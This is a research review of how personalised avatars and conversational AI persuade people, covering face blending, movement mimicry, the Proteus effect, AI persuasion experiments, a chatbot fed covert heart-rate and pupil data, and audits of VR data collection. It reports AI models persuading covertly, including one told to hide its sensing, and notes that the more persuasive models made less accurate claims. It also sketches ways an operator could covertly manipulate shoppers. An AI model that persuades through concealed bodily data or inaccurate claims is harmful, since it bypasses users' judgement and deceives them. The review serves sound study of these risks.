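Researchers have tested three simple ways to fit an avatar to one person: blending a viewer's features into another face, making an avatar copy a listener's movements, and changing the body that people see as their own. These methods need only a photograph or the tracking data that a headset already collects, not software that works out what someone is feeling.

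The evidence is strongest for the effect of changing a person's own avatar, although that effect is modest. Early experiments with avatars that imitate the user had striking results, but more careful experiments have mostly failed to repeat them.

### Politicians with a voter's features

People tend to like others who resemble them. In the 2000s, Bailenson and colleagues at Stanford tested whether voters would also favour a politician whose photograph secretly contained some of their own features. Because they used still images, the results are only indirect evidence about avatars in VR.

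To blend two faces, software marks matching points on both photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It moves each matching pair to a position between the two points and mixes the colours in the same proportion. A blend of 60% politician and 40% voter, in which each point lies 40% of the way from the politician's feature to the voter's, still looks like the politician.

In *Transformed Facial Similarity as a Political Cue* (2006), Bailenson and colleagues first tested this by blending the faces of a few dozen students with that of an unfamiliar politician. Hardly any of the students recognised themselves, even when their face made up 40% of the picture. They slightly preferred the politician when he resembled them. The preference was clearest among white men, whose faces blended most convincingly with the white male politician's.

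*Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008) reports three further experiments. A week before the 2004 presidential election, a national sample of American voters saw pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry. The researchers had blended one candidate's face with the voter's own, in the same 60:40 proportion, and the other candidate's with a different voter's. Independents and people with weaker party loyalties preferred the candidate blended with their own face, while strong partisans were not swayed.

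Resemblance mattered more when voters did not know the candidates. In 2006, the researchers showed another national sample the two candidates for governor of Florida, who were unfamiliar to most people elsewhere. Voters strongly preferred the candidate whose face had been altered to resemble theirs, and were unaware of the change. The last experiment used possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election and also varied their policies. Party and policy mattered much more than faces, but resemblance still helped the less familiar candidates.

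Blending tends to smooth the skin and make a face more regular, which could make any blended politician more attractive. The study sensibly used blends for both pictures, one with the voter's own face and one with another voter's, so blending alone cannot explain why voters preferred the one with their own features.

A customer meeting an AI shop assistant for the first time is like a voter judging an unknown candidate, so resemblance might have some influence there too. But customers also know the price and whether they need a jacket, and these may outweigh a familiar-looking face, as party and policy did for the voters. The voters also gave their opinions soon after seeing the pictures, which is different from casting a vote days later.

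### Likeness in a headset

An avatar can resemble someone in how it moves as well as how it looks. According to *Individual's Social Perception of Virtual Avatars Embodied with Their Habitual Facial Expressions*, people perceived avatars with their facial habits as similar to themselves, but not avatars with their facial appearance. A platform with face-tracking data might therefore make an AI avatar resemble a customer without having a photograph. The finding doesn't show whether the perceived likeness influences people.

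Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, tested influence, but with a much cruder likeness. Forty people in headsets discussed health with an AI coach whose avatar either matched their gender or didn't, and later chose a snack. Matching gender did not significantly affect whether they chose a healthy one. People, especially men, tended to look longer at a coach of the opposite gender.

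The matched group had 19 people and the other had 21. Groups this small can reliably reveal only a very large difference, such as 30% of one group choosing the healthy snack and 70% of the other. The experiment can't rule out much smaller effects, which would still interest a shop.

### Copying a listener's head movements

People in conversation often copy each other's posture and gestures without meaning to. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect, and in several experiments people liked a stranger more if the stranger had discreetly copied them. Copying is easy to automate in VR, because the software only has to store the user's headset readings, wait a few seconds and apply them to another avatar.

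Bailenson and Nick Yee, also at Stanford, tested this in *Digital chameleons* (2005). As Jarrett (2005) explains in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, 69 students in headsets listened for 195 seconds to a digital character talking about a proposed campus security policy. For half the students, the character repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it repeated the previous student's movements, so it moved like a human in both cases. The students it copied found it more persuasive and more likeable. They also spent more time looking at it, according to Bailenson and Yee (2007) in *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*.

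Eight students detected the copying, and the researchers left them out of the analysis, although the published summary describes the students as unable to detect it. If only students whom the character copied could notice it, the eight were almost a quarter of that group. Leaving them out also weakens the comparison, because it removes the most observant people from only one group. If observant people are harder to persuade, the copied group would seem easier to persuade even if copying had no effect.

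The 2007 paper extended the idea to touch. Ninety students in same-sex pairs used a motorised joystick to exchange recorded handshakes, then negotiated the lease of a flat. One student in each pair secretly received their own handshake back. Among these students, men liked their partners more than women did. The researchers had predicted this difference because handshaking was traditionally a male custom.

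### More careful tests of imitation

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) describes two experiments at University College London. Participants and a life-sized avatar took turns describing photographs to each other. One avatar mirrored the participant's head and upper-body movements after a delay of one or three seconds, while another used movements recorded in advance. The avatars appeared on a projector screen, not in a headset.

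In the first experiment, the researchers analysed the answers of 50 people. Average rapport was 0.69 with the avatar that copied them and 0.63 with the one that didn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but copying had no significant effect on trust, feelings of similarity or how smoothly the conversation went. The researchers tested several outcomes, so the one significant result may have been due to chance.

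Hale and Hamilton therefore preregistered their second experiment, publishing the number of participants and the planned analysis before collecting the data so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Forty people each met four avatars, two of which copied them. The researchers calculated that they had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. They found no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. In a virtual maze, people were also no more likely to follow the advice of an avatar that had copied them.

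A non-significant result may only mean that an experiment was too small, so Hale and Hamilton also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the first experiment, the rapport ratings were about three times as likely if copying had an effect as if it had none, which is weak evidence of an effect. In the preregistered experiment, they were 3.7 times as likely if copying had no effect, which favours no effect, but not strongly. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

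A later experiment used headsets again, with a larger sample of 117 people. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes telling a virtual man about groceries such as ketchup and light bulbs. He copied some people's head movements after two seconds, either as a mirror would or with left and right swapped. People he mirrored rated him slightly more positively than people he did not copy, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.20). Some further analyses came closer to significance or reached it, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. People he copied with left and right swapped liked him less than people he did not copy (p = 0.04).

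Other studies have also had mixed results. Hale and Hamilton describe an experiment by Verberne and colleagues in which copying made people like and trust one avatar more, but not another. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization*, people moved their arms more when an agent copied them. They reported feeling more comfortable on one of three questions, but copying had no overall effect on whether they wanted to meet the agent again.

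Imitation between real people is also less reliable at building rapport than is often assumed. *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* tested 180 women and found that a person's own tendency towards empathy influenced closeness and helping more than whether a stranger copied them. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, people rated a stranger who copied them as less likeable. The weak results in VR may therefore reflect the limits of imitation itself, and better avatars would not necessarily improve them.

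### How often people notice

The experiments also differ widely in how many people noticed that an avatar was copying them.

| Experiment | Delay | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital chameleons* | 4 seconds | 8 of about 35 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first experiment | 1 second | 11 of 36 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first experiment | 3 seconds | 1 of 26 |
| Hale and Hamilton, preregistered experiment | 3 seconds | 8 of 48 |
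| Conversation about groceries | 2 seconds | 0 of 79 |

In the first London experiment, a longer delay clearly made the copying harder to notice. The rest of the table does not follow this pattern, partly because the tasks and questions differed. People in the preregistered experiment met two avatars that copied them, which gave them more chances to notice. After the conversation about groceries, the researchers asked only whether people had noticed anything about the character's head movements.

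In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked people to distinguish another person from a computer using only one simple kind of movement. When the computer copied them, people did worse than chance at picking out the human. The computer was returning human movements, which makes the result less surprising. In another experiment, people were more likely to notice what an agent was doing when it mirrored their head movements than when it copied them without mirroring or turned them into different movements, such as a shake of the head into a nod.

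Mirroring is the version that seems most likely to make people like an avatar, but it is also the easiest to notice, which is a problem for a manipulative operator. Waiting longer before copying a movement could help to hide it. However, people who meet the same avatar every day would have far more opportunities to notice than participants who met it once for a few minutes.

### Copying facial expressions with a recent headset

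Most of these experiments copied only the head or upper body, and the characters could not hold a real conversation. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable system that used the Meta Quest Pro's face tracking. Twenty people each had four short conversations with an AI counsellor. In two of them, the counsellor copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching. The researchers also varied whether the counsellor's language was warm or neutral.

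The software treated a smile as real if the reading for the corners of the mouth stayed above a threshold for 30 frames, so it ignored most mouth movements caused by speech. If someone tilted their head by more than 10 degrees, the counsellor waited a second and then tilted its own head to match, up to 30 degrees. The total delay was about two to four seconds.

Copying raised the counsellor's average empathy score by 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant, while warm language raised it by a significant 6.9 points. The effect of copying came closest to significance on how human the counsellor seemed (p = 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The copying did not always look natural, and one participant described the counsellor's first head movement as "a bit eerie".

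Gomez and colleagues also found that women gave higher ratings after conversations in which the counsellor had copied them for longer. This is weak evidence that copying caused them, because the 16 conversations analysed came from only eight women. Also, the counsellor could copy a smile only when a woman smiled, and she may have smiled because she already liked the counsellor.

Studies in this area repeatedly find gender differences, but not in a consistent direction. Women responded more to the constant eye contact described earlier, while men responded more to copied handshakes. In the 2026 experiment, the relationship with copying time was significant only among women. Each technique may affect men and women differently, but analysing the two groups separately also nearly doubles the risk of a false positive. A platform that used these findings to choose different avatars for men and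 women could easily be acting on chance results.

### The Proteus effect

Software can also influence people by changing their own avatar. The Proteus effect is people's tendency to act in line with how their avatar looks. Yee and Bailenson introduced the term in *The Proteus Effect* (2007).

In one experiment, 32 students saw themselves in a virtual mirror with either an attractive or an unattractive face, then met a stranger who was working for the researchers. Students given attractive faces walked to within 0.98 metres of the stranger on average, compared with 1.74 metres for the others, and revealed more about themselves. The stranger could not see which kind of face a student had, so these differences cannot be explained by the stranger being friendlier to attractive avatars.

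In the other experiment, 50 students negotiated how to divide $100. Each student's avatar was shorter than the other person's, taller or the same height. When the other person proposed to keep $75 and give them $25, 72% of students with shorter avatars accepted, compared with 38% of those with taller avatars and 31% of those with avatars of equal height. Being taller therefore gave no advantage over being the same height, and most of the effect came from being shorter. With about 17 people in each group, the true difference between shorter and taller avatars could plausibly be anything from 3 to 65 percentage points.

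Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, found that an avatar's influence could continue outside VR. After about 15 minutes with a taller avatar, people negotiated more aggressively face to face than those who had used a shorter one. The researchers also found that players with taller and more attractive characters performed better in an online game. This evidence is weaker because players usually choose their characters, and different kinds of player may choose different ones.

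Researchers disagree about why avatars affect their users' behaviour. Yee and Bailenson argued that people observe their avatar and infer how someone who looks like that would behave. Another explanation is that the avatar brings certain ideas to mind, as any picture might. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* describes an experiment without headsets in which people whose avatars resembled members of the Ku Klux Klan wrote more aggressive stories. Either explanation could account for this, and *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* notes that few researchers have tried to find out which is right.

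If people have to identify with an avatar before it affects them, an operator would have to change the user's own avatar. If the effect comes only from the ideas that an avatar brings to mind, changing a nearby character might work as well.

### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses support the Proteus effect, the earlier one combining the results of 46 experiments and the later one 56. Both found an average correlation of a little over 0.2 between an avatar's appearance and its user's behaviour or attitudes, and the 2024 theoretical review puts it at 0.24. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later analysis also found a stronger effect in immersive VR than on flat screens.

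A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people (0.24 squared). With an effect of this size, a person with a tall avatar would negotiate harder than a person with a short one in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% if avatars made no difference. Like the weak trait predictions described earlier, this effect would be more useful across millions of users than on any one person.

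To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, researchers would need about 64 people in each of two groups. The original experiment on attractiveness had 16 in each, which gives roughly a one-in-four chance. Experiments this small will often miss a real effect, and those that detect one will usually overestimate it, because with so few people only an unusually large difference can be statistically significant.

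Journals are also more likely to publish positive results, which can inflate the average effect in a meta-analysis. The earlier analysis sought unpublished work from 28 researchers, but only 10 replied, which added four papers. The true average could be smaller than 0.24.

Some attempts to repeat findings have failed. Earlier research had suggested that an athletic avatar could lower people's heart rate and make exercise feel easier. When researchers tested this with 32 people cycling in VR, they found no effect on heart rate, perceived effort or how fast people thought they were going. A sample this small can't rule out a slight effect.

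Other experiments have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Exercising With a Six Pack in Virtual Reality*, people with ordinary-looking avatars were more active than people with the most muscular ones, according to *Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors*, a review of health research. The ordinary avatars looked more like their users, so one possible explanation is that people could not identify with a body so different from their own. The review also describes an experiment in which younger-looking avatars increased activity, but only among women.

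An operator could use the Proteus effect to manipulate users even though they can see their avatars. Someone may know that their avatar is short without knowing that this makes them more willing to accept a poor offer. Making customers' avatars slightly shorter whenever they enter a shop to haggle would therefore fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. No experiment described here has tested this with real customers and prices.

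### Seeing oneself recommend a product

An advertiser could also have a user's own avatar endorse a product. Sun Joo Ahn and Bailenson tested this in *Self-Endorsing Versus Other-Endorsing in Virtual Environments* (2011). People who saw a virtual version of themselves endorse a brand had a better opinion of it, and expressed a stronger intention to buy, than people who saw someone else endorse it.

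The result is relevant to advertising, but people often don't buy what they say they intend to. Part of the effect may come from the novelty of seeing oneself in an advert, which would fade if such adverts became common. Most people would notice that they were watching themselves, so the technique is less hidden than a blended photograph. They might still underestimate how much it affected them.

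A likeness can also encourage people to do something that benefits them. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed people a virtual mirror with either their present face or an older version of it. Those who saw the older face put an average of $172 of an imaginary $1,000 towards retirement, compared with $80 for the others. A company could use much the same technique to sell people an unsuitable pension.

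Software can now change what a person's avatar says as well as how it looks. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a VR prototype that rewrites the user's words and has the avatar speak them in a copy of the user's voice. The researchers plan to compare avatars that repeat the user's argument, improve it or reach the opposite conclusion. If people infer their attitudes from what their avatar does, hearing their avatar praise a product in their voice might make them like it more. They might instead reject words they never said. The prototype takes about 11.6 seconds to produce a reply, which is too slow for ordinary conversation.

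### Which effects have held up

Bailenson is an author of all the early studies of blended faces, constant eye contact, copied movements and the Proteus effect described here. One laboratory tends to reuse its equipment, tasks and methods of analysis, so a weakness in any of them can affect many results at once. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes independent replications especially valuable.

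Many researchers outside Stanford have found the Proteus effect, and two meta-analyses support it, though a large preregistered experiment would give better evidence of its size. The 2025 review by Bailenson and colleagues lists the influence of people's own avatars as one of five well-established findings. Most of them come from the same laboratory, but they also consulted 11 other scholars. The review does not list imitation as a separate finding. The effect of imitation failed its preregistered test, and the larger headset experiment did not clearly support it either.

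Blended faces influenced voters in national samples, which provide better evidence than a few dozen students would. But those experiments took place before preregistration became common in psychology, and they used photographs rather than avatars. The research on constant eye contact and self-endorsement is too limited to show how well either effect would generalise.

The Proteus effect is also the least personalised of these techniques. In the original experiments, the researchers assigned tall or attractive avatars at random. The results are therefore evidence that avatars can influence people, but not that a platform could increase the influence by fitting an avatar to someone's profile. Blended faces and copied movements do depend on the individual, but the evidence that they work in VR is much weaker.

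Almost all of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. One exception followed 81 students who met in VR over eight weeks, sometimes with avatars that resembled them and sometimes with avatars that all looked the same. When their avatars resembled them, the students felt more connected to their virtual bodies and moved more in time with each other. They also enjoyed the sessions less, so a platform that wants people to come back would have a reason to avoid such avatars.

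## Experiments on persuasion by conversational AI avatars

A conversational AI avatar can influence someone through what it says, how it tailors its words to that person, and its face and voice. Researchers have to test these separately, because comparing a personalised talking avatar with no avatar would not show which of them caused an effect.

Conversation with an AI clearly persuades people, but there is progressively less evidence on the effects of adding personal data, avatars and responses to live bodily signals. The largest experiments on AI conversation involved nearly 77,000 people. Using personal data seems to make the AI only slightly more persuasive. The fullest comparison of avatars with a text chatbot had 576 participants and found the avatars more persuasive, but a smaller experiment found no such advantage. The experiment that came closest to testing an AI that responds to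 live bodily signals had 24 participants.

### How much conversation persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. Opinions moved 11.76 points further among people who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o than in a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

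Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before answering, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

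This could be a problem for a talking avatar, because a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and few customers would listen that long. An AI that speaks through an avatar may lose much of the advantage it has in text, unless the face and voice make up for it.

Talking to an AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which measured how many signed a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so an avatar that changes people's opinion of a jacket will not necessarily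 sell more jackets. An instruction to concentrate on facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The correlations between the two effects were close to zero, but they are imprecise because they came from only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other.

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. It recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general assistant for eight weeks. For one group, the assistant slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation about the subject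 at the end of the study.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. If the assistant had no effect on them, it moved the other 60% by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6). That is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference.

The result is reassuring about general-purpose assistants, but less so about assistants in virtual shops. The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening in the conversation, whereas customers who walk up to a shop assistant have already started a conversation about what the shop sells.

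### What personal data adds

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the most precise estimate of how much personalisation adds. Some models used the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others also used nine details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts added 2.29 points.

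They also tested, in effect, a text version of the adaptation loop. At each turn, one model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This added 2.32 points for two openly available models but only 0.63 for leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies differed less from one another. Choosing replies by their predicted effect can therefore make a conversation more persuasive, but most of the effect came from the conversation itself.

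*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) provides the main evidence for a larger benefit. In its experiment, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that chance could explain. These figures suggest that the information raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.817 ÷ 1.213). However, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the confidence interval for the 81.7% increase ran from 26% to 161%.

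Other work on personalisation is limited and inconsistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly tested personalised messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes findings on personalisation as conflicting, and cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones.

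The small benefit in the largest experiments deserves the most weight because the estimate is precise. The benefit may be small because a conversation is already personalised. If someone objects to the cost of a policy, the AI can answer with an argument about cost, and knowing their age may add little.

These text experiments leave open how much a headset platform could gain from personal data. Age and party are different from a record of everything a customer has bought and which sales tactics have worked on them. The average benefit was 0.43 points, but it could be much larger for a few people who are unusually easy to influence. None of the experiments used signals from the body.

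### Avatars and shopping choices

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether AI avatars could persuade people to choose products with less packaging. The October 2026 study took place online, on ordinary screens, and randomly assigned 576 participants in the United States to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different avatar for at least five minutes. The avatars were a beluga whale that described changes to its Arctic home, imitations of the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot with an ordinary personality like the unnamed woman's, and the sixth had no conversation.

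Before and after the conversation, everyone chose between two products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. The two products cost the same, but one had less packaging. Each person's score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times they chose the product with less packaging. About two months later, 287 people returned and chose again.

| Group | People at the start | Rise in score straight after | Difference from no conversation, straight after | Difference from no conversation, two months later |
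|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 97 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.657 |
| Greta Thunberg | 100 | 1.070 | 0.609 | 0.451 |
| Emma Watson | 94 | 0.894 | 0.480 | 0.288 |
| Unnamed woman | 95 | 0.937 | 0.401 | 0.257 |
| Text chatbot | 95 | 0.621 | 0.002 | −0.048 |
| No conversation | 95 | 0.568 | – | – |

The last two columns adjust for people's starting scores and personal characteristics. Immediately after the conversation, all four avatar groups scored significantly higher than the group with no conversation, but did not differ significantly from one another. The text chatbot had almost no effect.

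The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had the same facts and neither had a famous or unusual character. The avatar group made 0.398 more low-packaging choices per person than the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about two extra choices for every five people.

However, people who had no conversation also raised their scores by 0.568 choices, more than half the rise in every avatar group. Repeating the task and answering questions about the environment were apparently enough to change many choices, so scores on this task can change easily. Comparing the groups removes the rise shared by all of them.

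The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody bought or received anything, and the products in each pair had the same price. After five minutes of talking about packaging with an avatar, some people may have chosen the product they thought the researchers wanted them to. The researchers also asked what share of a study bonus people would pledge to a climate cause, and no group pledged significantly more than the group that had no conversation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that avatars would change what people buy with their own money.

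The experiment also does not show which part of the avatar mattered. The avatar groups saw a character, heard a synthetic voice and spoke their replies, while the chatbot group read and typed. The images were static, so the characters could not gesture or change expression. The whole effect might have come from the voice, or from having to speak aloud.

The text chatbot may also have been less persuasive than it could have been. The researchers told it to keep its replies short and generally give figures only when asked, whereas the persuasive chatbots in the political experiments made long, fact-filled arguments. The unnamed woman followed the same rules, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show whether an avatar would be more persuasive than a text chatbot that made such arguments, which are text's main advantage.

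At the two-month follow-up, only the whale group scored significantly higher than the group with no conversation. Its score was not significantly higher than the average for the other avatar groups (p = 0.056), so there is little reason to think whales are especially persuasive. Only about half the original participants returned, leaving 45 to 52 in each group. Some had talked to the same avatar again between the two measurements, so the result does not show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. The whale was also the only character that significantly improved environmental attitudes immediately after the conversation, but no group had significantly better attitudes two months later.

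### Talking to an older self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for avatars. People in three groups of 23 talked for about seven minutes with an AI that played them 30 years older. Software aged each person's photograph, and a language model turned their life story and hopes into memories for the older self. One group typed their conversation, another heard the older self speak in a copy of their own voice, and a third saw the aged face move as it spoke. A control group of 23 talked to an unpersonalised voice.

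All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did. The adjusted difference was 0.60 for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the moving avatar, and the three versions did not differ significantly from one another. With 23 people in each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if the difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller but useful advantage for the avatar.

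The text group also saw the aged photograph beside the chat. The experiment therefore tested what voice and movement added to a picture, while the shopping experiment tested the combined effect of a picture and a voice. The two results may be compatible, since a still picture could account for some of the avatars' advantage in the shopping experiment.

Feeling connected to a future self may encourage people to save for retirement. Albrecht and colleagues cite a test in which bank customers who saw aged avatars of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. The test involved real accounts but not a conversation with an AI.

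### When a body does not help

In some experiments, a more human-like AI made no difference. The experiment by Lim and colleagues does not show whether an AI health coach's body made it more persuasive, because the researchers compared snack choices only among people who met the coach in a headset. These people felt more strongly that they were in the same place as the coach than a third group of 20 people who typed to a text version of it (3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but that feeling is not evidence that the coach influenced them more.

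*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared a text chatbot with two kinds of voice chatbot. The format had no significant effect on how lonely participants were or how much they socialised with other people. The trial did not measure persuasion, but it is another reason not to assume that a voice makes an AI more influential.

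Giving an AI a face may even put people off. Albrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces or a voice alone. They also cite earlier work in which nearly human realism caused discomfort and distrust. In their own experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the text, voice and avatar versions. An operator who blended a customer's features into an AI assistant could therefore make the customer like the assistant less, even though blending helped unfamiliar politicians in still photographs.

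*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing its voice or how it produces replies. This gives researchers a better way to separate the effect of a face from that of a voice. They could show the avatar to half the participants and let the others hear the same assistant without it.

### A chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

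No published experiment appears to have combined live biometric sensing with an AI avatar that adapts to persuade. The AI counsellor described earlier used live face tracking to copy people's expressions, but its purpose was to seem empathetic. The closest experiment on persuasion used a VR headset and live bodily signals but left out the avatar because a face and body could also have affected people's judgements.

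In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to have four spoken conversations each with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the software gave the model data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn, along with their resting averages. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the signals nor the instruction. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

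Before people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. They always learned about it halfway through, so the lower ratings could also reflect the order of the conversations.

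This striking difference does not show that the bodily signals helped, because the conversations with sensing also included an extra instruction to adapt, which could have made the model more persuasive by itself. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of their judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, and in 15.1% when it had only the instruction. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote. However, the judges did not test whether the model had identified anyone's feelings correctly, so made-up signal values might have had the same effect.

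A simpler possible explanation is that people found the chatbot more persuasive when sensing was on because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when sensing was on, compared with 92% when it was off. The size of the effect is also uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the extra change in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured opinions straight after each conversation and did not test whether people would act on them.

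### The missing experiment

A convincing test would put the same AI avatar in a virtual shop and randomly assign customers to four versions of it.

| Version | What the software receives | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only what the customer says | How well the avatar sells without personalisation |
| Fitted to a profile | The same, plus age, past purchases and similar data | What stored data adds |
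| Adapting to live signals | The same, plus the customer's gaze, face and movements | What live sensing adds |
| Adapting to false signals | The same profile and instructions, but signals recorded from someone else | Whether the live signals have to be the customer's own |

The version with false signals would solve the main problem in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. If it sold as much as the version with live signals, the software would not be exploiting the customer's bodily signals. All four avatars would need to give the same facts in replies of similar length, because the amount of information strongly affects persuasion.

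Participants would have to make choices with real money. Researchers could give each of them £20 to keep or spend in the shop, and deliver whatever they bought. Participants could return their purchases for a full refund a month later, having had no further contact with the avatar. If people who met the version with live signals bought more but also returned more, the avatar had probably bypassed their judgement instead of helping them find something they wanted. Refunds would also limit the harm to participants, who could not know beforehand exactly how the avatar would adapt.

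If 30% of customers bought from the avatar fitted to a profile and live signals raised this to 35%, the experiment would need about 1,400 people per version, or roughly 5,500 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the same formula as the earlier one for the cheerful and disappointed shop assistants. If live signals raised sales by only one percentage point, each version would need about 33,000 people. Few universities could put that many people in headsets, but a large platform could run the experiment on its own customers.

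## Detecting hidden collection and hidden influence

A platform that ran this experiment on its own customers would not have to publish the results, or even tell anyone about it. Outsiders have some ways to find out what data an application collects, but it is much harder for them to tell whether an operator has tailored an avatar to one person.

### Intercepting an application's traffic

Researchers can intercept an application's network traffic to see what data leaves a headset, then compare it with the application's privacy policy. Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021) did this in *OVRseen* with popular Quest 2 applications from the official Oculus store and SideQuest, an independent store.

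Encryption is the main obstacle to inspecting the data that applications send. Before an application sends data to a server, it checks a digital certificate that proves the server's identity, and the two then encrypt their messages. The researchers installed software on the headset that intercepted this traffic and presented its own certificate. Applications normally reject such a certificate, so the researchers altered their copies of the applications to accept it. They could then decrypt the traffic of 140 of the 150 applications they had chosen.

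The researchers used each application by hand for seven minutes and recorded its data flows. A data flow is a combination of an application, a type of data and a destination, such as a game sending a user ID to an analytics company. They found 1,135 flows and used language-processing software to check whether each application's policy disclosed them. About 70% of the flows were not properly disclosed. When the researchers also counted the policies of the platform and of other companies that received data, 74% of the flows were consistent with the policies. Much of the missing information was therefore available, but a player would have had to read several companies' policies to find it.

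Fifty-eight applications sent VR sensor data, such as movement or the play area, to outside companies. Each data flow counts once, whether the application sends the size of the play area a single time or a continuous stream of hand positions, so not all 58 necessarily passed on full recordings of how people moved.

*A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a newer audit that examined code instead of traffic. It searched 802 free applications for commands that request eye, face, hand or body-tracking data, and compared these with the applications' privacy policies. The commands and policies did not match for 17.5% of the applications from Meta's store and 18.3% of those from the store of Pico, another headset maker. These figures can't show whether disclosure has improved since 2021, because the earlier audit counted data flows and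 included ordinary data such as device IDs.

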